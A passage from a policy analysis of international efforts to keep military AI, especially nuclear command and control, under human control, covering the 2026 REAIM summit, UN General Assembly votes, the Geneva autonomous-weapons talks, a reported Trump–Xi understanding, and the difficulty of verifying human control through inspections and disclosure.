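The third REAIM summit, in February 2026, offered the kind of engagement outside the UN that American delegates had said they would welcome. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, 85 countries attended and 35 endorsed the summit's document on the last day. RSIS put the number of endorsements at 40 three weeks later, and the official list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since grown to 45, well short of the 63 states that supported the Seoul Blueprint. Neither the United States nor China is on the list, making this the first REAIM document that neither country has endorsed.

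About two-thirds of the 45 countries are European, if Turkey and the Caucasus count as Europe. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Singapore and Kenya also joined. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on the list.

The reported reasons better explain why governments in general hesitated than why the United States and China made their decisions. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries wary of signing joint agreements. RSIS mentions fears at the time that the United States might annex Greenland, as well as disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. It also attributes some loss of momentum to the summit's delay from the second half of 2025 to February.

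The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to hold themselves back while their adversaries went ahead. He said Russia and China were moving very fast, which made it urgent both to develop military AI and to keep working on its responsible use. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, gave a different reason for governments' reluctance, saying that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text.

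Afina's explanation is the most discouraging one for anyone who sees the statements as first steps toward a formal limit. The A Coruña text includes audit trails and incident reporting, which an inspector could one day examine. If governments drop out as the texts become more exact, adding a little more detail at each summit is unlikely to produce such a limit.

The list of names allows a rough comparison of these explanations. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all NATO members that rely heavily on American protection, are not on it. They may have wanted to avoid irritating Washington, although a few months earlier all four had co-sponsored resolution 80/58, which the United States opposed. They are also close to Russia and arming quickly, so they might have been reluctant to promise procedures that could slow them down, which would support Afina and Brekelmans. However, the dispute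 over Greenland had worsened since the resolution, and some governments may just be slow to sign. One summit is too little evidence to separate the effect of the wording from that of the politics.

Some observers suggested that the UN discussions had drawn support away from REAIM. RSIS calls this misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea back both and intended the resolutions to take the summits' ideas to more states. The UN vote drew 167 states in favour and the A Coruña document only 45 endorsements because voting for a discussion requires almost nothing of a government, while endorsing the document means telling its own armed forces that they should keep records and report incidents.

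The summit ended with no sign of another in 2027. RSIS thinks REAIM could survive without the two superpowers, since middle powers created it, but that it should stop producing new documents and concentrate on putting the existing ones into practice. Middle powers can improve how their own forces test and buy AI, but they cannot commit American or Chinese forces to limits.

### The UN resolution on nuclear command

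In 2025 Mexico put forward the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), usually known as resolution 80/23, "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. That verb is unusually firm for a non-binding text. The resolution also covers the systems that detect an attack and transmit orders, whereas in Lima Biden and Xi had covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

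The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states that had not yet done so to adopt and publish policies affirming that NC3 systems containing AI will remain under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The policies should also put that principle into practice. Governments could then voluntarily tell other states how they were carrying out the policies, as far as national security allowed. The Assembly called for confidence-building measures and put the subject on its agenda for 2026.

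A published policy would let other governments compare a state's conduct with a definite standard and ask about any gaps, though it would not prove that the state was keeping its promise. For example, if a policy required two officers to examine the raw sensor data before passing on a warning, the state would at least need to explain a later decision to remove one of them.

In the preamble, the Assembly quoted the Lima affirmation and urged other governments to make "similar explicit declarations". The United States and China had never issued the affirmation as a joint text, but the resolution gave it a permanent place in a UN document. The preamble also quotes the broader wording on "informing and executing" decisions, which it presents as long-standing French and British policy. It does not name the United States, which had adopted that wording with them in 2022, perhaps because Mexico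 doubted that the Trump administration still supported it.

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, on the same day as resolution 80/58. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained. Britain and France opposed a text in which the sponsor had quoted their policy with approval. The United States opposed the same text even though it quoted an affirmation by the US president, and China abstained even though it had made that affirmation itself a year before.

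### What the nuclear powers objected to

France delivered a joint explanation for itself, Britain and the United States on 31 October 2025, after the committee vote. *Explanation of vote* (2025) begins by reaffirming the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as the foundation for disarmament. According to RSIS, the three governments said they could not support Mexico's resolution because it failed to reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves.

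Pakistan complained that the resolution left out risks at the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons outside NC3, and that it did not account for differences in how nuclear-armed states manage these systems and how much they disclose about them.

The complaint about benefits is accurate. The Assembly acknowledged that AI might help to verify disarmament, but did not mention that it might make early warning more reliable. Two states without nuclear weapons made related points, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted for the resolution but said that the text could have better highlighted how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It also thought that one paragraph mixed up general digital risks, such as intrusion, with risks specific to AI. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks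 and opportunities.

Still, lack of balance is a weak reason to vote against a text instead of abstaining, and the sponsors had evidently tried to meet the objections. Egypt's delegate said Mexico had given up a considerable part of its ambitions to win wider agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back". Switzerland and Japan also praised Mexico's revisions.

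In these explanations, no government claimed the right to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, and none withdrew an earlier promise. That suggests they still accept the norm, at least in its narrow form. Dislike of the forum can explain some of the votes. Russia said it wanted the nuclear states to talk first, and the American delegates opposed any UN role in governing AI. But it does not explain the votes of Britain and France, which co-sponsored the general resolution on military AI in the same Assembly. They were willing to discuss military AI at the UN as long as the subject was not their nuclear forces.

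| Text | United States | China | Russia | Britain and France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 80/58, military AI in general | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against | Co-sponsored |
| Resolution 80/57, autonomous weapons | Against | Abstained | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| Resolution 80/23, AI in NC3 | Against | Abstained | Against | Against |
| A Coruña document | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Endorsed |

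Any state can ask the Assembly to vote separately on part of a resolution, and the United States, Britain, France and Russia requested the votes on this one. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records separate votes on two paragraphs. The paragraph on the technical weaknesses of AI, such as hallucinations, passed by 104 to 7 with 47 abstentions, and the one putting the subject on the agenda for 2026 passed by 104 to 8 with 44 abstentions. There was no separate vote on the demand for human control. The opponents therefore did not single out that norm for rejection. They also did not use a separate vote to support it, although a government that accepted the demand but disliked the rest could have asked for a vote on that paragraph and voted yes.

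The evidence suggests that the nuclear powers accept the principle but do not want other states to supervise how they apply it. RSIS similarly argues that they wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. This reluctance is a bigger obstacle to verifiable limits than a quarrel over forums, because the Assembly had asked for published policies and voluntary information, with an exception for national security, and inspectors would ask for far more. Publication alone is unlikely to have been the problem for Britain and France, which had already publicly stated their policy. They may have been more worried about explaining how it worked in practice, or about a yearly debate in which more than a hundred states without nuclear weapons could press them on it. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, also identifies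 the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one of the resolution's main limitations.

Russia's proposal that the nuclear states should talk first would be reasonable if they were doing so. Before the Lima meeting, the American official Paul Dean also said that a pledge on human control would be welcome "in a P5 context", according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. The P5, the five permanent members of the Security Council, are also the nuclear-weapon states recognised by the non-proliferation treaty. They have sponsored an expert dialogue on nuclear risk since 2009, but the Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025) notes that it does not cover AI. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed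 states on putting the principle into practice.

American delegates told the committee on 3 November 2025 that the obstacle to nuclear disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" but the failure of China and Russia to engage in meaningful arms control. They have a point, because 118 votes from states without nuclear weapons cannot replace talks among the states that have them. But the same delegates voted against setting up a group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, saying they shared the goal and objected mainly to the cost.

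### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons made slight progress in 2026. On 5 September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to an AFP report in Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The agreement settled, at least for now, a definition that diplomats had discussed for more than a decade.

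The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons then met in Geneva in November, where seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Nearly 100 states supported negotiations on a legally binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). On 21 November, the delegates agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding.

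Reports of the outcome differ in emphasis. The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said that the 128 participating states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the effort as stalled. From 2024 to 2026, the Geneva group's task was to "consider and formulate" elements for an instrument, without deciding whether it should be binding. Diplomats are now supposed to work on the instrument itself, but whether it will be binding is still undecided. That is progress, though Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

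Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favorably. Stop Killer Robots criticized its "watered-down mandate". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker text to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, while many advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia.

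The United States could have blocked the decision to draft an instrument, because the Geneva conference works by consensus, but it did not. A year earlier, it had voted against resolution 80/57, in which the Assembly called for completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It may tolerate a process that it can stop at any time, even though it opposes one in which a majority could outvote it. Because of the consensus rule, the Geneva process will produce a limit on autonomous weapons only if Washington and Moscow both accept it.

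States that want a treaty sooner could move the talks to the General Assembly or outside the UN. In 2025 most states still preferred to keep the talks in Geneva, according to Palayer, Bruun and Boulanin. A treaty without the main military powers would not constrain the forces that worry its supporters most, but it might still make the weapons it covered harder to defend in public or sell abroad.

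### The understanding in Shenzhen

When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, he called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In China's account of the talks, cited in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi said the two sides could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to set up an AI safety channel. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, instead of artificial intelligence.

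Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying they agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

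China's account was more general. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quoted China as saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Chinese officials had also used that phrase in September, so it may restate an existing position. Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

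| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Readouts from both governments with almost the same sentence | Bessent's interview, and a general phrase in China's account |
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" or "major" operations, according to Bessent |
| Human role | Control | Involvement, according to Bessent; control, according to China |
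| Agreed wording that others can quote | Yes, and the General Assembly has quoted it | None |

The Shenzhen understanding could cover far more than the Lima affirmation, because most military decisions do not involve nuclear weapons. Bessent's account presumably includes nuclear strikes, which are major military actions, though the reported remarks do not mention nuclear weapons. How much else the understanding covers depends on which of Bessent's sentences is closest to what the presidents said.

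Suppose an American commander orders an attack by a thousand drones, and each drone then chooses its own target. This would satisfy a rule that a human must be involved in launching a major attack, but it would break a rule that humans must be involved in any military decision that AI makes. The stricter rule would conflict with Directive 3000.09, which allows weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, and it would rule out much of what an Autonomous Warfare Command might want to buy, so Trump is unlikely to have promised it. The looser rule fits American policy much better, but hardly anyone proposes to let software start a war, so it would limit very little.

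"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". The Lima commitment has many gaps, but both governments named its subject and accepted its verb. If China automated some part of its conventional forces, the United States could not point to a Chinese statement accepting Bessent's version.

The remarks still have some value. When Biden left office, the incoming administration had given no assurance that it would take up the Lima affirmation. Now one of its senior members had called a broader principle "very important" and said that competition over AI would not affect it. The administration was restricting China's access to advanced chips at the time, and Trump had rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He was still apparently willing to agree with Xi on human involvement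 in war, so the idea does not depend entirely on Biden's party. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed using it to negotiate a Manchester Compact on keeping AI under human control (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, the powers that did not endorse the A Coruña document. However, the proposal concerns AI in general, and governments could easily exclude their armed forces from it. Britain voted against resolution 80/23, and other governments may question that vote if Britain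 asks them to include military AI.

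## Whether anyone could check compliance

If Trump and Xi put their understanding on military AI in writing, each government will still want to know whether the other is keeping to it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether states can verify them. Agreements on missiles and warships mostly limited things that inspectors could count or measure. A promise of human control concerns who or what operates a machine, which is much harder to observe.

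### Why control is hard to see

A missile silo takes months to build, and satellites can photograph the work. Where photographs are not enough, inspectors can use instruments. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of neutron detectors that identified banned Soviet missiles, and find no equivalent for AI. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce results that most experts would accept as conclusive.

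Two launch posts with the same buildings, antennas and crews would look the same in a satellite image, even if an officer reads the order and turns a key at one, while software reads the order and closes the circuit at the other as an officer watches. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, calls this problem invisibility and adds two more. The code may be too complex for an inspector to understand, and states have strong reasons to keep it secret.

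Software is also easy to change. Mittelsteadt warns that a state could alter a system's code immediately after an inspection. A technician can install a new program in minutes, whereas rebuilding a demolished silo takes months, which gives rivals time to notice.

Mittelsteadt borrows a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought verification needed only to detect a militarily significant breach in time to deny the other side its benefit. That standard works well for weapons that a state accumulates over years, but less well for automated launch, because a single hidden connection could matter as much as fifty. But a state that automated its retaliation to deter an attack would want its rivals to know, since they can't be deterred by a system they don't know about. The states with the most reason to hide automation are those that want speed or distrust their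 own crews.

The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may be unable to verify human control of one another's nuclear weapons. According to ORF, states without nuclear weapons argue that this uncertainty makes rivals more suspicious of each other, whether or not anyone has automated anything.

### Two properties that decide what states can verify

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two variables to explain why some technologies are easier to limit than others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how far its military and civilian versions share a development path, whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable way, and how fast a civilian version can become a military one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends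 to be high where each extra unit is cheap.

Inspectors need to see more to rule out cheating when distinguishability is low, and they learn more about other things in the process when integration is high. The two variables therefore affect opposite sides of the trade-off between assurance and security that Coe and Vaynman described.

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
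|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Mature long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Nuclear materials: states accept intrusive inspections because these reveal little else |
| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections | Modern drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies and found strong support for it. They call the bottom right of the table the "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall there. The signs of military use would be in source code, and the same code might support many other weapons and commercial products. They consider these obstacles insurmountable, but this is a forecast based on the older cases. They do not claim that technology alone determines whether states agree.

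Human control of nuclear launch does not fit neatly into any of the four boxes. Whether a person or a program is in control is just as hard to see as whether software is civilian or military. But nuclear forces have few uses and are fairly isolated from other forces, which should make inspection less dangerous. This isolation is weakening in places. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon's strategy for linking sensors and commanders across all the services includes nuclear command. The prospects for inspection therefore differ from one part of the launch chain to another. An inspector at a shared sensor hub could learn a great deal about conventional operations, while one looking at a firing switch in a silo would learn much less.

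Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states should try to limit behaviour instead of capabilities. A navy doesn't need to read a robot boat's code to see whether the boat kept an agreed distance from its ships. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), Su, Wan and colleagues similarly propose rules for provocative activities involving AI, modelled on the 1972 incidents-at-sea agreement and a 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities. But a state discovers a breach of such rules only after the damage is done, which may be tolerable for a near-collision between boats but not for a nuclear launch.

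### The launch chain step by step

The chain begins with warning, where software increasingly helps sort sensor data. Evidence of human control would include a rule that people examine the data before an alert goes further, duty rosters, and logs of who opened which data and when. A state's own auditors could see all of this. Foreign governments can photograph the radar but not the screens inside. If they saw the logs, they would learn what the sensors detect, what they miss and how long they take, which would help those governments hide a real attack or fake one. Even the origin of the training data is sensitive because, as RSIS notes, an adversary who tampered with the data could make the system ignore particular threats.

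At the assessment step, officers judge whether the warning is real. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* imagines an American officer who has less than two minutes to evaluate an alert and report it. The best evidence that people control this step is that they sometimes disagree with the machine. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Rather than wait for another such case, a state could plant false alarms in its drills and record how often and how quickly its officers reject them. A crew that never rejected an alert would add little control. These results would be the most informative evidence in the whole chain, but they would also show an enemy which false alarms the officers believe. A state could publish a yearly average instead, but foreigners would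 have to take its word for the figure.

The decision itself leaves the least to observe. Some governments publish who may take it. Su and colleagues cite India, where only the political council of the Nuclear Command Authority can authorise nuclear use. Such documents reveal little that an enemy could use. Evidence from a real or rehearsed decision, such as a recording or a time log, would reveal where the leader shelters, who takes over if the leader dies and how long they deliberate, all of which would help an enemy planning to destroy the leadership first. Even this evidence would not prove compliance, because a state could show a procedure in which its president decides and still have another that works without the president.

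Authentication confirms that an order comes from an authorised source. Permissive action links, for instance, prevent a crew from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. Arms Control Association's *The New Synergy Between Arms Control and Nuclear Command and Control* describes a newer method, in which a weapon and its command authority generate keys from tiny manufacturing variations in their own chips. Nobody has to store the keys, so hackers cannot steal them. Both methods give good evidence of which source sent an order but none of whether a person was involved, since software with access to the code could send a valid order. Keeping part of the code only on paper, in a sealed container that people must open by hand, would give better evidence that a person was involved. Foreign visitors might safely see a mock-up of the container, but if they saw the real message format or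 channels, they could try to forge or jam an order.

Execution is the most physical step, in which crews operate switches wired to the missile. A visitor could watch a crew work at a disconnected console and follow the wiring, though this might also reveal how fast the crew reacts and how a saboteur could disable the post. Some of this information gets out anyway. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) draws on an American military document with new details of how the United States tests its nuclear weapons and command procedures. Submarines are harder to inspect, because no state would let a foreign inspector aboard one on patrol. For weapons without a crew, Su and colleagues suggest banning autonomous nuclear weapon systems before anyone fields one. They add that the ban might have to cover every autonomous vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms, since a state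 could otherwise call its system conventional.

The evidence is therefore strongest at the end of the chain, although AI is most likely to be used at the beginning. The Lima sentence covers the decision, which is the stage outsiders can see least.

### How far inspections would help

Negotiators who cannot agree on what inspectors may see often argue about how many sites they may visit. An illustrative calculation shows why the number of visits may matter less than it seems. Suppose that a state has 40 command sites, that 2 of them are in breach, and that inspectors visit 10 at random. They miss both sites only if both are among the 30 they do not visit. The chance of including at least one is

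1 − (30 × 29)/(40 × 39) ≈ 44 per cent

That is only the chance of being in the right building. Now suppose that inspectors visit all 40 sites, but that each inspection of a site in breach spots the breach only one time in five, because it consists of code that the inspectors may not read. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.8² = 36 per cent

Inspecting a quarter of the sites with a perfect test is more useful than inspecting all of them with a poor one. Ten visits with the poor test would give inspectors only about a 10 per cent chance of catching a breach. With a test that worked four times in five, ten visits would give them a 36 per cent chance, the same as 40 visits with the poor test. Since every visit exposes secrets, negotiators should care more about making breaches easier to recognise than about adding visits.

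Repeating the inspections helps if inspectors miss breaches by chance. Five annual rounds of 40 poor inspections would catch at least one breach 89 per cent of the time, provided the rounds were independent. But if inspectors miss the breach because the program switches itself off during visits, they will miss it every year.

### Options from least to most intrusive

Publishing doctrine would be the least burdensome step for states, and resolution 80/23 already calls for it. Su and colleagues found in October 2025 that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had not yet expressed a clear official position on AI in nuclear forces. The commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces had said in 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which allows for a later change. Even matching statements might mean different things. In China the term NC3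 refers mainly to software and applications, whereas the American definition includes the whole infrastructure for detecting attacks, planning and directing forces.

A government could also announce that it had reviewed its own safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised launch. The European Leadership Network's *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026) recommends these "fail-safe" reviews because they need no negotiation, treaty or verification. A review could make an accident less likely even if rivals did not believe the published summary.

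Governments could go a little further by exchanging descriptions of their procedures. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes regular reports from military officials on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, together with independent audits. For procedures too sensitive to share, states could adapt a method from *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). Each side would write a full description and run it through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. It would then give the other side only the string. If a dispute arose years later, either government could reveal its description, and the other could recompute the string to confirm that the text had not been altered. The warhead scheme combines American and Russian hash functions so neither country has to rely on the other's mathematics. The description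 might still have been false when it was written, but a government that wanted to lie would have to choose its false account in advance.

Incident notification would help in a crisis. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* suggests dedicated procedures for communicating about AI incidents, and the channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 might be a starting point. If a Chinese warning system malfunctioned and forces went on alert, a quick call could stop American officers from misreading the alert. A government has reason to make that call, but less reason to report an embarrassing failure that nobody else noticed. The government receiving the notification may also suspect a trick.

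Shared test standards would reveal more about how a state thinks, but the state would not have to disclose its results. Two governments could agree, for instance, that anyone who uses AI for early warning should test it against sunlit cloud, missing data and deliberate deception, and repeat the tests after each change. Nautilus Institute's *Formal Methods for NC3 Systems* describes a stricter version, already used for parts of Amazon's cloud storage, in which engineers prove mathematically that code meets its specification and repeat the proof whenever they change the code. This would partly solve the problem of changing software, at least for the simple programs that pass on an order. It is much less suited to a neural network that interprets radar data, because nobody can write an exact specification of what an attack looks like.

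States could let foreign officers observe exercises in person. The European Leadership Network mentions the Vienna Document as a model for giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. Under that document, European states exchange military information and notify one another of major activities. Observers at a launch drill could see that people have a role and whether they have time to think, though they would know that the host had chosen the crew and the script. Allies could try this with each other first, to find out how much observers learn about human control and how much they learn about other things.

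Hardware that requires a human action is more convincing, because it does not depend on a performance. Mittelsteadt proposes a way to inspect it without opening the whole system. Engineers divide a weapon's computers into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay closed and which inspectors assume contain AI. Every command to an open zone passes through a checkpoint. If the checkpoint accepts a command to fire only from a human-operated switch, it does not matter what the closed zones contain. On an armed drone, for example, a closed navigation program could send coordinates to the weapon but could not make it fire.

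This method would take years to introduce. Mittelsteadt concedes that the parts of many existing systems are too closely connected to separate easily, that checkpoints might slow a system down, and that greater transparency brings greater risk of cyberattack. The method may suit a nuclear launch post better than a drone, because few commands ever need to reach the firing circuit. It would be almost useless for software that recommends targets, because an inspector would trace every strike to a person, however little that person had thought about it. The inspector would need the approval logs to tell whether anyone was exercising judgment, and an army at war is unlikely to share them.

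On-site inspection is the most intrusive option. Inspectors could hash the launch software on each visit and compare the results, which would reveal any alteration without giving them the code. But *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), which deals with the instruments inspectors use to examine warheads, warns that hashing source code can miss tampering with software libraries, firmware or hardware. A launch computer presumably has the same weak points. Mittelsteadt suggests monitoring a system between visits with a device that hashes the code regularly, or with a sensor that picks up the radiation the computer emits as it runs. It is hard to imagine a nuclear-armed state accepting either, since spies can use the same emissions to work out what a computer is doing.

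AI might make inspections more productive. Several states suggested in their replies to the United Nations that it could help monitor arms control agreements. But if Daley is right, better analysis may also make states less willing to hand over their records.

### What carries over from data centres

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements deals with the computing behind the largest AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. It proposes six layers of verification, any one of which could in principle expose a violation if fully developed. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and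 interviews with staff.

Researchers have since worked out parts of this in more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster of chips, as raw evidence of what the cluster did. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think these methods could also help monitor future international agreements.

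| Method | Would it work for nuclear command? |
|---|---|
| Checking the location and owner of chips | No. A state may keep chips at a permitted site and still connect them to a launch system |
| Security features inside AI chips | No. Command software can run on ordinary processors |
| Recording data traffic | No. The traffic would include warnings and orders |
| Measuring power use | No. A launch program uses too little power to notice |
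| Scanning what users ask a model and what it answers | No. Inspectors would be reading secret warning data |
| Physical inspection | In part, for switches and wiring |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | In part, though staff may face severe punishment |
| National intelligence | Yes, with uncertain results |

Compliance in nuclear command would be hard to check mainly because a violation could be small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects inspectors to know about the large computing clusters under an agreement, but says that chip monitoring cannot cover small secret data centres. That gap may be acceptable for a rule on training large models, because a small site cannot do the forbidden work. In nuclear command, the forbidden work would happen at a small secret site. The program might not even involve AI. A few lines of ordinary code could order a launch whenever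 contact with the capital was lost, and a search for AI chips would not detect them.

Baker and colleagues deliberately limited their study to large-scale computing. Their methods might still help verify a different military rule, such as a limit on training very large models for targeting. But even data centres are not yet easy to check. Baker and colleagues think states will probably be able to evade the technological layers until engineers make substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on evasion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as feasible today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

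The methods that rely on people transfer best, because a secret launch system needs engineers to build it and crews to maintain it. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues consider the programmes' effectiveness unclear even for AI companies, since it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A nuclear command would choose a few very loyal people for this work.

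### A checkable version of the Lima sentence

In Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not machines, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A version that the other side could partly check might have four clauses. Neither government has proposed this wording, and the numbers are only examples.

1. Neither party will launch a nuclear weapon unless an authorised person has ordered that launch after learning of the events that prompted it.
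2. Every launch post will have a break in its firing circuit that two people must close by hand. No software will be able to close or bypass it.
3. Each party will publish which offices may order a launch. It will also give the other a sealed description of its launch procedures, and replace it within 30 days of any change.
4. Once a year, at short notice, each party will demonstrate the break at three launch posts that the other selects from an agreed list. It may cover all other equipment.

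The timing rule would close a loophole in Lima by forbidding a leader to switch on an automatic system in peacetime and call that a decision. Outsiders could hardly ever check compliance directly, but if a defector or an intercepted document revealed such an act, the rule would make clear that it was a breach. The firing-circuit rule goes beyond Lima, which does not cover execution, and is included because an inspector can examine a switch.

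If 2 posts out of 40 lacked the break, inspectors making only three visits a year would have about a 15 per cent chance of selecting at least one of them in a given year, and about 55 per cent over five years. These figures assume that the breach continues, that the host has no time to install a break before inspectors arrive, and that inspectors recognise a missing break when they see it, which would be an unreasonable assumption for a rule about software.

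Even this modest scheme might reveal more than either government would accept. A rival with good satellites would learn little from a list of fixed silos and their control posts, but a list of mobile launchers would help it find them. The parties might have to begin with fixed posts and submarine equipment shown in port, and rely on trust and intelligence for submarines at sea and missiles on trucks. China and the United States also have different mixes of these forces, so the same rules would expose one more than the other.

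Inspectors would still be unable to check much. A state could build a launch post that was not on the list, or run a hidden wire around the break behind one of the covers. Inspectors could confirm that two people must act, but not that they would ever refuse. An AI system might write the order that an official then signed. The draft also leaves out warning and assessment, because showing how people control them would reveal too much about the sensors. A launch in response to a false alarm could therefore satisfy all four clauses. NTI (2025), an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports a similar concern among its advisers that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient. Longer decision times and better warning systems would reduce the danger of a launch on a false alarm, and a state can adopt both without waiting for rivals to verify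 them.

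## What became of earlier declared norms

People who see the statements on military AI as first steps expect governments to declare a restraint, get used to it, and then write it into an agreement, as they have sometimes done before. Five earlier commitments offer a rough test of that expectation. They concern nuclear weapons in orbit, biological weapons, military exercises in Europe, the targeting of nuclear missiles, and cyber operations. Three of them led to agreements that forbid something, but only the commitment on exercises in Europe also led to a right to inspect.

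### Nuclear weapons in orbit

Western governments began proposing limits on weapons in space in the late 1950s, and they usually wanted inspections. *Outer Space Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that the Soviet Union would not discuss space unless the United States also gave up its missile bases abroad. In 1962 a committee of American diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers unanimously advised President Kennedy to oppose a ban. Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, explains that they feared foreign inspectors would learn about America's secret spy satellites. They also knew that the United States could not detect a nuclear weapon once it was in orbit.

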